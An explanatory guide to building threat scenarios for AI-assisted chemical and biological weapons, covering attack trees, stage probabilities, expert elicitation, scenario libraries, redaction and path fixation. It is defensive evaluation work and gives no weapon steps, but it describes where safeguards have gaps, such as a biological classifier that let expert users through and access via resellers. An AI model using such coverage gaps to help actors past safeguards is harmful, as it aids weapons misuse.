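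An attack tree does. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath, then breaks each of those down in turn. Schneier's example is a burglar who wants to open a safe. This is the main part of the tree:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it is easy to open later
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
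    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe the owner
      - Threaten the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

The burglar needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node. For example, the burglar can overhear the combination only if the owner says it and the burglar is listening.

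Once the tree is complete, the analyst researches the items at the ends of the branches and works upwards. The simplest question to ask of each is whether it is possible. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. On Schneier's illustrative values, the burglar has two possible attacks, which are to cut the safe open or to bribe the owner. Costs follow similar rules:

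cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest branch

cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches

If the burglar has no special equipment, the cheapest attack is to bribe the owner for $20,000. This figure passes up through each OR node to the top, so opening the safe costs $20,000. The defender might respond by giving a raise to the person who knows the combination, which makes them harder to bribe. If a bribe now costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the owner. Adding $60,000 to the cost of bribery has therefore added only $40,000 to the cost of the burglary. Similarly, a model's refusal to help raises an attacker's costs only to those of using the next-best source of help.

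Schneier also suggests ignoring attacks that cost more than $100,000 if the safe's contents are worth no more than that. This is sensible for thieves, who want a profit. A terrorist does not expect one, so in a weapons scenario the limit should come from the actor's budget. Costs also depend on skill. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract on attack trees from a guide to server security, notes that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires others to do the work. Time estimates may be more useful for an attacker who can do the work personally. The extract recommends modelling as many types of attacker as the analyst realistically needs.

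Drawing the whole attack tree can also correct a team's sense of what is difficult. When Schneier drew one for PGP, a program that encrypts email, he found that the length of the encryption key, which people argued about most, hardly mattered because an attacker could far more easily record what the user typed. A team of biologists could make a similar mistake by focusing on the most scientifically interesting stage when most attempts would fail at a more routine one.

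Ordinary AND nodes do not show the order of events. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) adds a "sequential AND" for goals that require the attacker to complete the steps in a set order. The difference affects how long an attack takes. If one step takes three months and another takes two, a group that can divide the work could finish both in three months under an ordinary AND, but would need five under a sequential one. Someone working alone would need five months in either case. If only four months were available, a group could therefore complete the steps under an ordinary AND, but a lone actor with the same skills could not.

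A threat scenario follows one complete route through the tree. For biological threats, Batalis divides the route into two phases. In planning and design, the actor settles on an idea, gathers information and works out detailed instructions. In physical execution, the actor carries out those instructions. Even with a perfect plan, the actor must still complete the second phase, which varies widely in difficulty and cost and which a chatbot cannot do. Batalis also notes that much of the information a chatbot offers is available elsewhere, and that real projects backtrack, repeat steps and change their order. A scenario should therefore mark the stages an actor could repeat after a failure.

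### Marking where the model could help

For each stage, the writers should ask what would stop this actor. If the answer is missing information, confusing instructions or poor planning, a model might help. If it is a lack of money, permission to enter a building or trustworthy partners, a model cannot supply them. Meta accordingly says it may consider an actor's costs and barriers such as access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. A model might still advise the actor on overcoming such a barrier, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

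A model can still help once the actor moves from planning to physical work. Unlike a website, it can respond when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, which Anthropic cites as a reason why AI differs from earlier sources of information. The actor still has to do the work by hand, and some of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction is ready. One of the main disagreements about AI and biological weapons is how far written advice can replace this knowledge.

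A scenario should state the limits of its evidence as well as its conclusions. In a 2024 pilot, for example, Anthropic asked eight people to carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. The company found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well with or without it, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. A study this small could detect only a very large effect, and success at basic procedures reveals little about hard ones. Anthropic has since co-sponsored a larger study. A scenario writer could cite the pilot as a reason to doubt that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop every beginner, but should mark the confidence as low.

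Analysts should record evidence and assumptions separately. "Three specialists, interviewed separately, expected most beginners to fail at this stage" is evidence, while "The group will not recruit a specialist" is an assumption, and if it is wrong the whole assessment may have to change. Analysts should also record their confidence separately from the probability. They might write down 50% because they are very confident that success and failure at a stage are equally likely, or because they have almost no idea how hard the stage is.

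A second expert should then look for gaps in the scenario. Schneier, who invented attack trees, advises giving the tree to someone else to add whatever the first analyst missed, and repeating this as often as necessary, possibly over several months. In a book chapter, he describes art thieves in California who bypassed the alarms on houses' doors and windows by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw. A reviewer who checked only whether the alarms worked would have missed that route.

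Reviewers should check details as well as look for missing routes. Zhang's lone extremist has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, but the code that summarises the profile puts this person in the tier for people who run their own models. The cybercriminals' skill with AI is also one tier higher in the code than in the description. This matters because a developer can monitor people who use its consumer chatbot but not people who run a downloaded model. A second reader could catch the discrepancy in minutes, whereas an evaluator who saw only the code would test for the wrong actor.

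### A one-page scenario record

The finished scenario should fit on a page, with sensitive details in a separate document that fewer people can open. In the example below, every entry is invented and letters stand for the stages.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Scenario 12, version 3, with the date and the names of the writer and reviewer |
| Outcome | X, which meets all four criteria. It is net new because this actor could not otherwise achieve it |
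| Actor's capacities | Three people who use consumer chatbots and can follow written methods but not solve problems alone. They have a shared facility, $30,000 and five months |
| Aims and tolerance of risk | They want X and nothing less. They would risk prison but would stop if anyone questioned them |
| Baseline | The internet, without general-purpose AI |
| Pathway | A, then B and C in either order, then D, then E |
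| Bottleneck | D |
| Main assumptions | They recruit no specialist. A failed attempt at D costs them two weeks and attracts no attention |
| Reviewer's objection | They would lose the use of the facility before finishing D. Unresolved |
| What would change the assessment | Evidence that similar people can complete D unaided |
| Ability to test | Diagnosing a failed procedure from a written description, on a harmless subject |

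| Stage | What stops the actor | Could a model help? | Chance without it | Chance with it | Evidence and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (planning) | Very little | They don't need it | 90% | 90% | Three interviews agree. High |
| B (planning) | Sources contradict one another | Yes, by sorting good sources from bad | 60% | 90% | A trial on a harmless subject. Medium |
| C (physical) | They need permission to use the facility | No | 80% | 80% | Past cases. Medium |
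| D (physical) | They cannot tell why an attempt failed | Perhaps, by diagnosing the failure | 10% per attempt | 30% per attempt | One small trial, and experts disagree. Low |
| E (physical) | Someone may notice them | No | 50% | 50% | Past cases. Low |

If each percentage is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones, the chance of completing the whole pathway is their product. With one attempt at D, that is

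without the model: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 2%

with the model: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 10%

Most of the increase comes from D. The overall chance of success would be about 3% if the model helped only at B, and about 6% if it helped only at D. Perfect help at a stage where the actor already succeeds nine times in ten can raise the overall chance by only a ninth, but at a stage where the actor succeeds once in ten, it could multiply it by ten. Analysts therefore learn more from testing a model on the stage where the actor is most likely to fail than on the stages for which they have the most test questions.

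The model's uplift also depends on how much time the actor has. If the group has time for five attempts at D, each with the same chance of success, the chance of completing D rises from 10% to 41% without the model and from 30% to 83% with it. The totals become about 9% and 27%. The uplift grows from about 8 percentage points to 18, although only the time available has changed. If the scenario left out the time horizon, an evaluator could not tell which figure applied.

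These numbers look more exact than they are. The result depends heavily on the estimate for D, which has the weakest evidence. It can also change with how analysts divide the pathway. If they think a stage has a 50% chance of success, then split it into five smaller stages and give each 80%, the stage's estimated chance falls to 33%, although they have learned nothing new about the actor. To correct for this, analysts can estimate the chance for the whole pathway separately and investigate any large gap between the two answers. The product is more useful for finding which stage matters than for predicting how often attacks would succeed.

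### Drawing out expert judgement

Most entries in such a record depend on expert opinion, and how a team collects those opinions affects what the experts say. In a workshop, the method Meta uses, experts from different fields can correct one another immediately. If a chemist assumes that the actor can keep a facility running for a year, a former police officer may explain why neighbours would report it within weeks. But the first number mentioned tends to pull later estimates towards it, and junior people may not want to contradict a famous professor. Everyone in the room also hears about every stage, which is undesirable when the subject is a weapon.

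Interviewing experts separately prevents them from copying one another and lets the interviewer limit each of them to a single stage. Schneier saw a similar advantage in attack trees, since an analyst can use the overall result for one part of a system without knowing the details behind it. Interviews also reveal disagreement more clearly. Suppose three experts put the chance of completing a stage at 10%, 15% and 60%. The average is 28%, which none of them believes. The interviewer might find that the third expert had imagined an actor with a well-equipped laboratory, in which case the team needs a better description of the actor and new estimates. But no single expert sees how the stages affect one another, so the interviewer has to notice when two answers conflict.

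In role-play, people try to plan as the actor would, with the actor's budget, deadline and sources of information. RAND, an American research organisation, had teams plan fictional attacks this way, with and without a language model. Role-play can expose problems experts forget to mention, such as a team wasting its first week arguing. It also shows whether people ask a model for the help analysts expect. But it takes much longer than an interview, and the players are usually law-abiding professionals who know they face no consequences for failing. The results also depend heavily on who takes part and what resources they have, as Zhang notes of expert red teaming in general. A single role-play is therefore weak evidence of how likely an attack is to succeed, though it may be good evidence that a scenario has left something out.

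For most scenarios, it is sensible to interview experts separately, write a draft, and then hold a workshop on the points where they disagreed. The interviews record each expert's opinion before the group can influence it, and the workshop resolves misunderstandings that interviews cannot. Teams can save role-play for a bottleneck that the experts still dispute. With any method, teams should describe the same actor to every expert, or they will mistake different assumptions about the actor for differences of opinion.

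### Repairing a weak draft

Scenarios often contain errors that are easy to miss because the prose sounds reasonable. For example, a first draft might read: "A well-resourced group uses a frontier model to plan, develop and carry out an attack that achieves outcome X."

"Well-resourced" puts no limit on the group. A group with unlimited money and time can hire every specialist it needs, so the model contributes almost nothing. If an evaluator imagines a poorer group, the same model may seem decisive. The draft is compatible with both findings, so no test could contradict it. Writers can fix this by giving the group a budget, a deadline and at least one thing it cannot do. The limits should not be so tight that the group would fail whatever help it got, since every model would then look safe.

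"Develop" is too coarse a stage to test because it might contain a dozen tasks, only some of which a model could help with. To check whether a stage is too coarse, writers can ask two experts what would stop the actor there. If the experts name different obstacles and both are right, the stage needs splitting. Writers can stop splitting once each stage has one main obstacle and an evaluator can think of a proxy task for it. Further detail would add little to the test and would make the document more dangerous if it leaked.

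The draft also assumes that the model helps at every stage. Writers who start by asking how AI might contribute will reach this conclusion because a chatbot can always offer some advice. They can avoid this by first writing the scenario without AI and noting where the actor fails. In the invented example, the three people fail mostly at stage D, where they cannot tell why their attempts go wrong. A better draft would read: "Three people with $30,000 and five months reach stage D but cannot diagnose their failures. A model that diagnosed them correctly often enough would let the group continue to stage E." An evaluator can then ask how often the model would need to be right, and find a harmless procedure on which to measure its accuracy.

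## Building and maintaining a scenario library

A team will learn little about a lone specialist or a large organisation from a scenario about three people stuck at stage D, however carefully it is written. Developers therefore need a library of scenarios, each labelled by features such as the type of actor and the kind of help the model gives. The labels make gaps easier to find. For example, a team with twenty scenarios might feel well prepared until someone sorts them by actor and finds that eighteen involve small groups of amateurs, perhaps because the colleague who wrote most of them used to study such groups. Without the labels, the team could have gone on adding similar scenarios for years.

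A scenario library also helps people choose safeguards. Batalis advises policymakers to work out how harm occurs in various scenarios before they assemble measures to interrupt it. Someone who has studied only one scenario can't tell whether a measure would help in the others.

### Three public collections

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, produced an early scenario library for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024) contains seven short narratives, or vignettes, about actors who might use AI to develop a biological threat. It arranges them in a table of four actors (an untrained "dabbler", a terrorist group, a disgruntled graduate student and a nation state) and five goals.

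The vignettes fill fewer than half of the twenty cells, and a legend explains why the rest are empty. In some, the goal is beyond the actor's ability. The legend groups the others together as cases where either current AI tools would be of little practical use or the actor would have no interest in the goal. Readers can see that the analysts considered these combinations, and can dispute the reasons for dismissing them. The legend would be better if it separated usefulness from interest, because a group may have no interest in a goal for decades, whereas an AI tool that is of little use today may be useful next year.

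Five of the vignettes end by describing future advances that could change the assessment. In one, the analysts put the success rate of some design software at 20–50%, and expected that a rate above 90% could save the actor substantial laboratory work. The library's maintainers can plan to reassess that vignette when the software passes 90%.

Meta groups its five chemical and biological scenarios under three outcomes. Two scenarios concern the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to small cells of low or moderate skill. Two more concern highly skilled, well-resourced groups and weapons equivalent to the most harmful known ones. The last concerns a group with extensive resources that develops a biological weapon with new capabilities. Each scenario gives evaluators something to test, such as a model's ability to summarise technical information for people without expertise.

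MITRE's table includes a graduate student who has plenty of skill but works alone and in secret. The student fits none of Meta's five descriptions, because all of Meta's actors are groups and the most skilled are also the best funded. Meta may cover such a person in unpublished detail, but outsiders can't tell.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) listed the tasks involved in a bacterial attack instead of writing narrative scenarios. They divided the process into nine categories, the categories into 27 elements, and the elements into 117 tasks. Under each task they listed queries, or questions an adversary might need to answer to complete it.

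The research team drafted the categories and elements, and ten biosecurity experts corrected them and then listed the tasks. The team asked the experts to leave out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism and to choose ones that would matter for at least the next five years. The experts also labelled each task by whether it was essential, whether it applied only to certain objectives or pathways, whether it was technical or operational, and how much AI might help with it. An evaluator could use these labels to find, for example, every essential task on which the experts expected AI to help extensively.

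Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 queries. At least three people worked on every task, and five on those where AI seemed likely to help most. Researchers then removed queries that made no sense or that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside queries about terrorism in general for possible use elsewhere. That left 1,361 queries, with between 30 and 279 in each category. This variation may reflect either the complexity of the work or the writers' knowledge.

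The team planned to turn queries into test questions by having people write prompts from them, borrowing questions from existing benchmarks, and running role-plays in which participants acted as adversaries. It would then keep only the prompts that ordinary search tools could not easily answer, so that a good answer from a model would be evidence of uplift. The finished set contains 1,010 questions (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*).

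| Collection | Structure | Coverage | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde and colleagues | Seven vignettes in a table of four actors and five goals | Individuals, terrorist groups and states | How an actor would deliver or use a weapon |
| Meta | Five scenarios under three outcomes, with enabling abilities | Chemical and biological weapons, at several levels of skill | People who act alone; the steps in each scenario, which Meta withholds |
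| Ackerman and colleagues | Categories, elements, tasks and queries | Technical and operational work, from the first decision onwards | Every threat except bacteria; a specific actor for each task |

A developer could combine the best features of all three. The layers in the benchmark framework make revision easier because analysts can change one task without changing the rest. But a list of tasks does not show who would carry them out, or with how much money and time. MITRE's table is a better model for recording those details.

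### Finding gaps with a grid

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to look for missing scenarios. Analysts choose the features in which scenarios can differ, list the possible values of each, and consider every combination. A simple grid might use these four features:

- **Actor:** lone amateur, lone specialist, small group, organisation
- **Assistance from the model:** explaining, planning, troubleshooting, operating software
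- **Resources:** low, medium, high
- **Access to the model:** public chatbot, programming interface, downloaded copy

Four types of actor, four types of assistance, three levels of resources and three forms of access give 144 combinations. Few teams could write that many good scenarios, let alone keep them up to date. A more modest aim is to include every pair of values from different factors in at least one scenario. For example, at least one scenario would involve a lone specialist with a downloaded model, and at least one would involve troubleshooting on a low budget. Sixteen scenarios can cover all 73 pairs. Each cell in the table below is one scenario. The row gives the actor, the column gives the assistance, and the cell gives the resources and the form of access.

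| | Explaining | Planning | Troubleshooting | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lone amateur** | Low, chatbot | Medium, interface | High, downloaded | Low, downloaded |
| **Lone specialist** | Medium, downloaded | Low, downloaded | Low, chatbot | High, interface |
| **Small group** | High, downloaded | Low, downloaded | Low, interface | Medium, chatbot |
| **Organisation** | Low, interface | High, chatbot | Medium, downloaded | Low, downloaded |

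The library needs at least sixteen scenarios. The four actors and four kinds of assistance alone make sixteen pairs, and each scenario contains only one.

To see why sixteen is enough, suppose resources and access also had four values each. One can then fill a four-by-four table so that each value of resources appears once in every row and column, each value of access does too, and each combination of the two appears exactly once. Listing the table's sixteen cells gives a 16-run orthogonal array, which is a set of combinations where every pair of values from any two features appears equally often.

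Resources and access have only three real values each, so the analyst replaces the spare fourth value of each with one of those three. In this table, the spare value of resources became "low" and the spare value of access became "downloaded". Replacing the spare value keeps every pair of real values already in the table and makes some pairs appear more than once, so the analyst can choose whichever real value deserves the most attention.

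Some combinations may be impossible. Suppose the team decides that an organisation cannot have low resources. This rules out 12 of the 144 combinations and two of the sixteen scenarios. The team should raise the resources in both scenarios to "medium", which keeps all 72 remaining pairs. Deleting the scenarios would also lose four possible pairs, such as an organisation that uses the model to operate software. With many exclusions, one repair can undo another, and the team may need more than sixteen scenarios.

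Analysts should call a combination "impossible" only if its elements contradict each other, and should record who excluded each combination, when and why. Otherwise they will tend to exclude whatever they find hardest to imagine.

The table covers every pair of values but only 62 of the 168 possible combinations of three. For example, it has no scenario in which a lone specialist uses a downloaded model for troubleshooting, although every pair within that combination appears somewhere. This could be one of the most worrying cases, because the actor knows enough to use good advice and the developer can't monitor a downloaded copy. Covering every combination of three would take at least 48 scenarios. It takes less work to start with 16, ask experts which larger combinations concern them, and add those.

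A pair can also appear only in a scenario that fails for another reason. The one organisation in the table that gets help with planning uses a public chatbot, where the developer might notice it and close its account. An analyst could wrongly conclude that help with planning is of little use to organisations, when the obstacle was relying on a public chatbot to get it.

The grid's usefulness also depends on which features it includes. This one leaves out the actor's aims and possible help from an insider, and it does not show whether an actor stuck on one pathway could switch to another. A team that already has scenarios should place them in the grid before writing new ones, since any that do not fit may reveal a missing feature.

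### Keeping the library current

Each scenario needs an owner, who answers questions about it and decides when to revise it. If the whole team owns a scenario, each member may assume that someone else is checking it. The owner should have a deputy, particularly if the owner is a contractor, and should not be the only person who can approve a change.

Each scenario record carries a version number, and the library should keep every earlier version with a note of what changed. A note might read, "Chance of completing D with the model raised from 30% to 40%, after a second trial on a harmless subject." Evaluators need this history because a test that suited version 3 may not suit version 4. Reviewers can use it to see whether estimates changed because of new evidence or because a release was approaching.

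Fixed headings also make changes easier to follow. One of Anthropic's risk reports has a chapter on the production of non-novel chemical and biological weapons, with separate headings for the threat model, the relevant AI models, their current capabilities, and changes to Anthropic's safeguards since the previous report.

Scenarios that become outdated quickly need more frequent review. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year, and LaLonde and colleagues recommended revisiting their analysis at least that often. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that models can change so much between evaluations that judgements about thresholds become obsolete within months.

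Some parts of a scenario, such as the tasks that Ackerman and colleagues collected, stay accurate much longer than its assumptions about models. A team could therefore review the descriptions of actors and stages every year, and the assumptions about models whenever a major new model appears.

The features in the index can become outdated too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. A cyber library that still sorted attackers only by technical skill would misclassify some of the most dangerous ones. The finding may not apply to weapons development, which also requires physical work, but it is a reason to check whether the features in a weapons library are still useful.

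Teams should retire scenarios as well as add them. Meta, for example, may remove an outcome or scenario that no longer meets its criteria. An outcome can stop being net new because it has become easy to achieve without AI, which puts the public in more danger even though the scenario no longer belongs in an AI developer's framework. The company should then tell a government body that can act on the threat. Teams should keep retired scenarios in the archive and explain why they were retired, so that nobody writes the same scenario again by accident and the team can reopen it if circumstances change.

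### Events that should reopen scenarios

Some events should prompt a revision before the next review date, and a scenario's owner can write down in advance which ones. Meta lists literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses among its sources of new risks. Two developments in the summer and autumn of 2026 would have affected many scenarios at once.

The first came in July, with a brief on AI agents that operate biological software. These agents can plan, remember earlier steps and use other programs with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that they could let people without training use specialised tools, and could help experts attempt designs that would otherwise be impractical. The brief calls its findings preliminary and draws heavily on expert opinion, so it gives stronger grounds for reviewing a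 scenario than for changing its estimates by any particular amount. Testing is needed to establish how well agents perform such tasks.

LaLonde and colleagues would need to revisit at least two of their vignettes. They expected that the dabbler and the terrorist group could use chatbots, but probably not specialised biological software. MITRE's own computational biologists needed up to 80 hours of work to install some of that software. If an agent can install and run it, that obstacle shrinks, although both actors would still lack much of the laboratory skill and equipment they need.

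The analysts partly foresaw this, since they expected chatbots to become the usual way of operating such software. But they assessed the two kinds of tool separately, and the Forum points out that a combination may have abilities that neither part shows when evaluators test it alone. A library that files chatbots and biological software under different headings needs a place for scenarios that use both, which in the grid above is the "operating software" column. A team whose grid predates such agents would have to add that column and at least four scenarios, one for each type of actor.

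In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described real cases, including five in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no private company had published such evidence before. Most of the scientists were connected with state-supported research or laboratories, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz called the cases "several potential plots", which is stronger than Anthropic's wording. The owner of a scenario should therefore record what the original source claims.

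The cases suggest several changes to a typical library, even though the intent behind them is uncertain. Many scenarios assume that the person asking the model for help is also planning the attack. Anthropic says that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic science or defensive. A scenario about a state programme should therefore describe the user and the threat actor separately. A user who does not know the programme's purpose will be sincere when they explain their request to the model.

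Claude's help was often mundane. In one case it drafted an entire research funding application in about an hour. In another, which Anthropic's safeguards had confined to its weakest models, Claude did mostly clerical work, with some data analysis and study design. Scenario writers who think only about laboratory problems could easily overlook a large programme's need for money, approval and progress reports.

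Some users reached Claude through resellers, one of which served more than a dozen unrelated customers. This suggests adding resellers to the grid as a fourth form of access. The number of combinations would rise from 144 to 192, but sixteen scenarios would still be enough because the underlying array already has room for four forms of access. Four of the eight cells marked "downloaded" would become "reseller".

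Two of the cases also show that a safeguard designed around only one part of a scenario library can leave other parts uncovered. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests, mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The scientists in both cases were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses, and the classifier let most of their work through, as Anthropic intended. The company concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

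The cases are a poor guide to how common each type of actor is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it could only choose from what it had detected. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A library owner should add scenarios about experts working for a state and keep those about lone amateurs, who may be missing from the cases because they were blocked at the first request, used another company's model, or did not try.

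### Protecting sensitive detail

A library is more dangerous than any single scenario in it, because it brings together information that an attacker would otherwise have to find and organise. Ackerman and colleagues judged that their categories and elements added nothing substantial to the published literature, but that the full, ordered list of 117 tasks could serve as a blueprint for an attack, so they restrict that list to vetted users. After a further review, they withheld details of four of the nine categories from the public version of the schema. They offer the complete schema on request to people with an established record in AI safety.

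A company could divide its own library in a similar way.

| Version | Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Outcomes, types of actor, number of scenarios, date of the last review |
| Working record | Threat modellers, evaluators and the executives who decide on releases | The one-page scenario record, with letters for the stages |
| Restricted annex | A few named specialists and vetted outside reviewers | What the letters stand for, and the detailed evidence for each stage |

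The annex should be on a separate system that logs everyone who opens it. The order of the tasks is part of what makes them dangerous, so the company can store the contents of each stage apart from the list that gives their order. A chemist who reviews stage C doesn't need to read about D or E. Staff should also keep the annex out of general search tools and any model training data.

A public summary can be informative without being dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, offers sample wording that describes a small group with about $15,000 and no education beyond an undergraduate degree in science or a related subject. The sample identifies specialised laboratory technique as a major barrier and explains what model advice would therefore be worrying. Readers can then see which actor the developer had in mind and consider whether the tests suit that actor.

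Redaction can affect the tests. Ackerman and colleagues offer versions of their questions with placeholders for the names of bacteria and places. These are probably safer to share, but whoever runs the test must choose what to fill in. The researchers warn that a model may contain more or less information about a dangerous organism than about a harmless substitute, so a reassuring result with the substitute may be misleading.

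Redaction is also hard to do consistently. The first paper on the benchmark framework withholds the details of some categories in its appendix, but still gives a few examples from them. These examples are too general to help an attacker much, but a similar slip in an internal document could be serious. Someone who did not write the document should read all of it before it leaves the restricted system.

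Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its biological cases, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This is a good reason, but it prevents independent biologists from checking whether a particular laboratory's work was as suspicious as Anthropic thought. Ackerman and colleagues did not name the model in their pilot because it refused so few questions that publicising the results might have helped someone misuse it. As a result, other researchers can't repeat the pilot on the same model, and its users don't know it was the one tested. Companies that keep their libraries secret from one another may also all miss the same scenario.

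A company could regain some outside scrutiny by publishing the features in its grid and the share of feature pairs its scenarios cover. It should be more careful about publishing the grid itself, since an empty cell might show an attacker a gap in the company's coverage. Vetted reviewers could inspect the full grid and publish their opinion of it. They would also need access to the annex, because the scenarios could be wrong even if they fill every cell.

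## Avoiding fixation on a single end-to-end path

Path fixation is the mistake of treating one end-to-end pathway as the whole threat. A team can fill every cell of its grid with a scenario and still spend nearly all its time on one of them. It interviews experts about that pathway, builds tests for it and briefs executives on the results, until people in the company say "the threat" when they mean that one sequence of stages. The team can find the mistake hard to notice because its work on that pathway may be very good.

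### How fixation arises

Some fixation begins with a memorable story. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a small sealed container of test tubes to a briefing for officials in a building next to the White House. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) reports that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and that Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. An official who saw the container would probably remember a virus and a chatbot for years, and might never consider another scenario. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* calls this tendency to rely too much on vivid or recent events availability bias.

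Fears about terrorists using unconventional weapons have exceeded actual events before. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026), whose subtitle refers to "a history of hype", describes how worried US Vice President Dick Cheney became about a chemical or biological attack after September 2001. The anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* This record is a reason to check whether a scenario is prominent because of the evidence or because it is easy to picture. It does not show that AI will leave the risk unchanged, and Bergen's subtitle also allows for "a dystopian future".

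Other teams fixate on the first account they hear. Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* defines anchoring as a tendency to tie an analysis to the earliest important piece of information, so that later judgements rarely move far from it. Suppose the first expert a team interviews describes a complete route from intention to harm. The team writes it down and asks four more experts to comment. These experts correct some of the stages and estimates, but nobody asks them whether the actor would take a different route. The draft then appears to have the support of five experts, although four of them considered only the route the first one chose.

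Artner and colleagues also describe "satisficing", or settling on the first plausible hypothesis. Threat modellers are especially prone to it because one plausible route is enough to make a scenario look finished. They can also stick with a route after losing the evidence for it. Dhami and colleagues (2024) explain that Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who developed several methods for reducing bias, believed that analysts may not adjust their beliefs enough after someone discredits the evidence behind them. If the first expert later withdraws a claim, the team ought to reconsider why it chose that route, even though it is much easier to just delete the claim.

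Tests can also keep a team on one path. A good test takes months to build, and it then produces a score for every new model, which executives learn to expect. A scenario without a test has no score and gradually drops out of the briefings. According to Transformer, most evaluations of AI and biological risk measure how well a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates such risks, says the operational side is less well understood. Yet operations can determine how much harm an attack does. The Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 had made a chemical weapon but released it crudely, and killed far fewer people than it might have. A test of chemical knowledge would have revealed little about the release, which was the stage that limited the harm.

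### The lone actor with a virus

Hersman and Nelson argue that the field has become "overly focused" on one scenario, a lone terrorist with a virus, and pays much less attention to states and terrorist groups. They also object to using tests about pandemic viruses as a proxy for other threats. Chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person require different technical steps, so an AI model that does badly on virology tests might still give good advice on chemistry. They add that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and safeguards designed only for the worst case would miss this warning sign.

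Developers' published documents support only part of this criticism. Meta's chemical and biological scenarios all involve groups, and MITRE's vignettes include a nation state, but Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to stop novices. Hersman and Nelson do not measure how much effort goes into each type of threat, and outsiders could not easily do so because companies keep much of the work secret. Their criticism seems stronger for tests and safeguards than for companies' written scenarios.

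One researcher studied the lone actor with a virus in depth and chose that narrow scope deliberately. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, considers one to five people who take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It asks how likely they are to cause an epidemic, which it defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti breaks the question into six estimates:

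- how many people there are with various levels of scientific training
- what share of them could do the technical work
- what share of those the authorities would still catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack would be to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then considers a future AI system that gives many more science graduates the technical skill and helps them plan. On his central estimates, without further safeguards, the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Everyone was very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the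 annual chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so even a long study of one pathway left the answer uncertain by a factor of nearly a hundred.

Righetti gives three reasons for his choice: a narrow scope allows more depth and rigour, epidemics could kill more people than most other threats, and lone actors are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. The third is a good reason for someone who studies uplift, but the actor whom AI might help most may not be the one most likely to succeed. Righetti writes that other threats, such as state programmes, "require separate analysis", and that his estimate may be better read as a lower bound on total biological risk.

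A narrow study leads to path fixation only if readers forget how narrow it is. An executive who hears "1% a year" could easily mistake it for the whole risk from AI and biology, and conclude that a safeguard against lone actors deals with most of that risk. Righetti and his critics in this debate are not really opponents, and he thanks Nelson, among many others, for discussions that helped his report.

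In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues more broadly that developers pay too much attention to how bad an attack would be and too little to how likely it is. As a result, he argues, they neglect conventional attacks, which kill thousands of people every year. Many terrorist attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, and AI could help attackers overcome both. He wants companies to hire specialists in conventional weapons and to consider likelihood as well as severity when they review risks.

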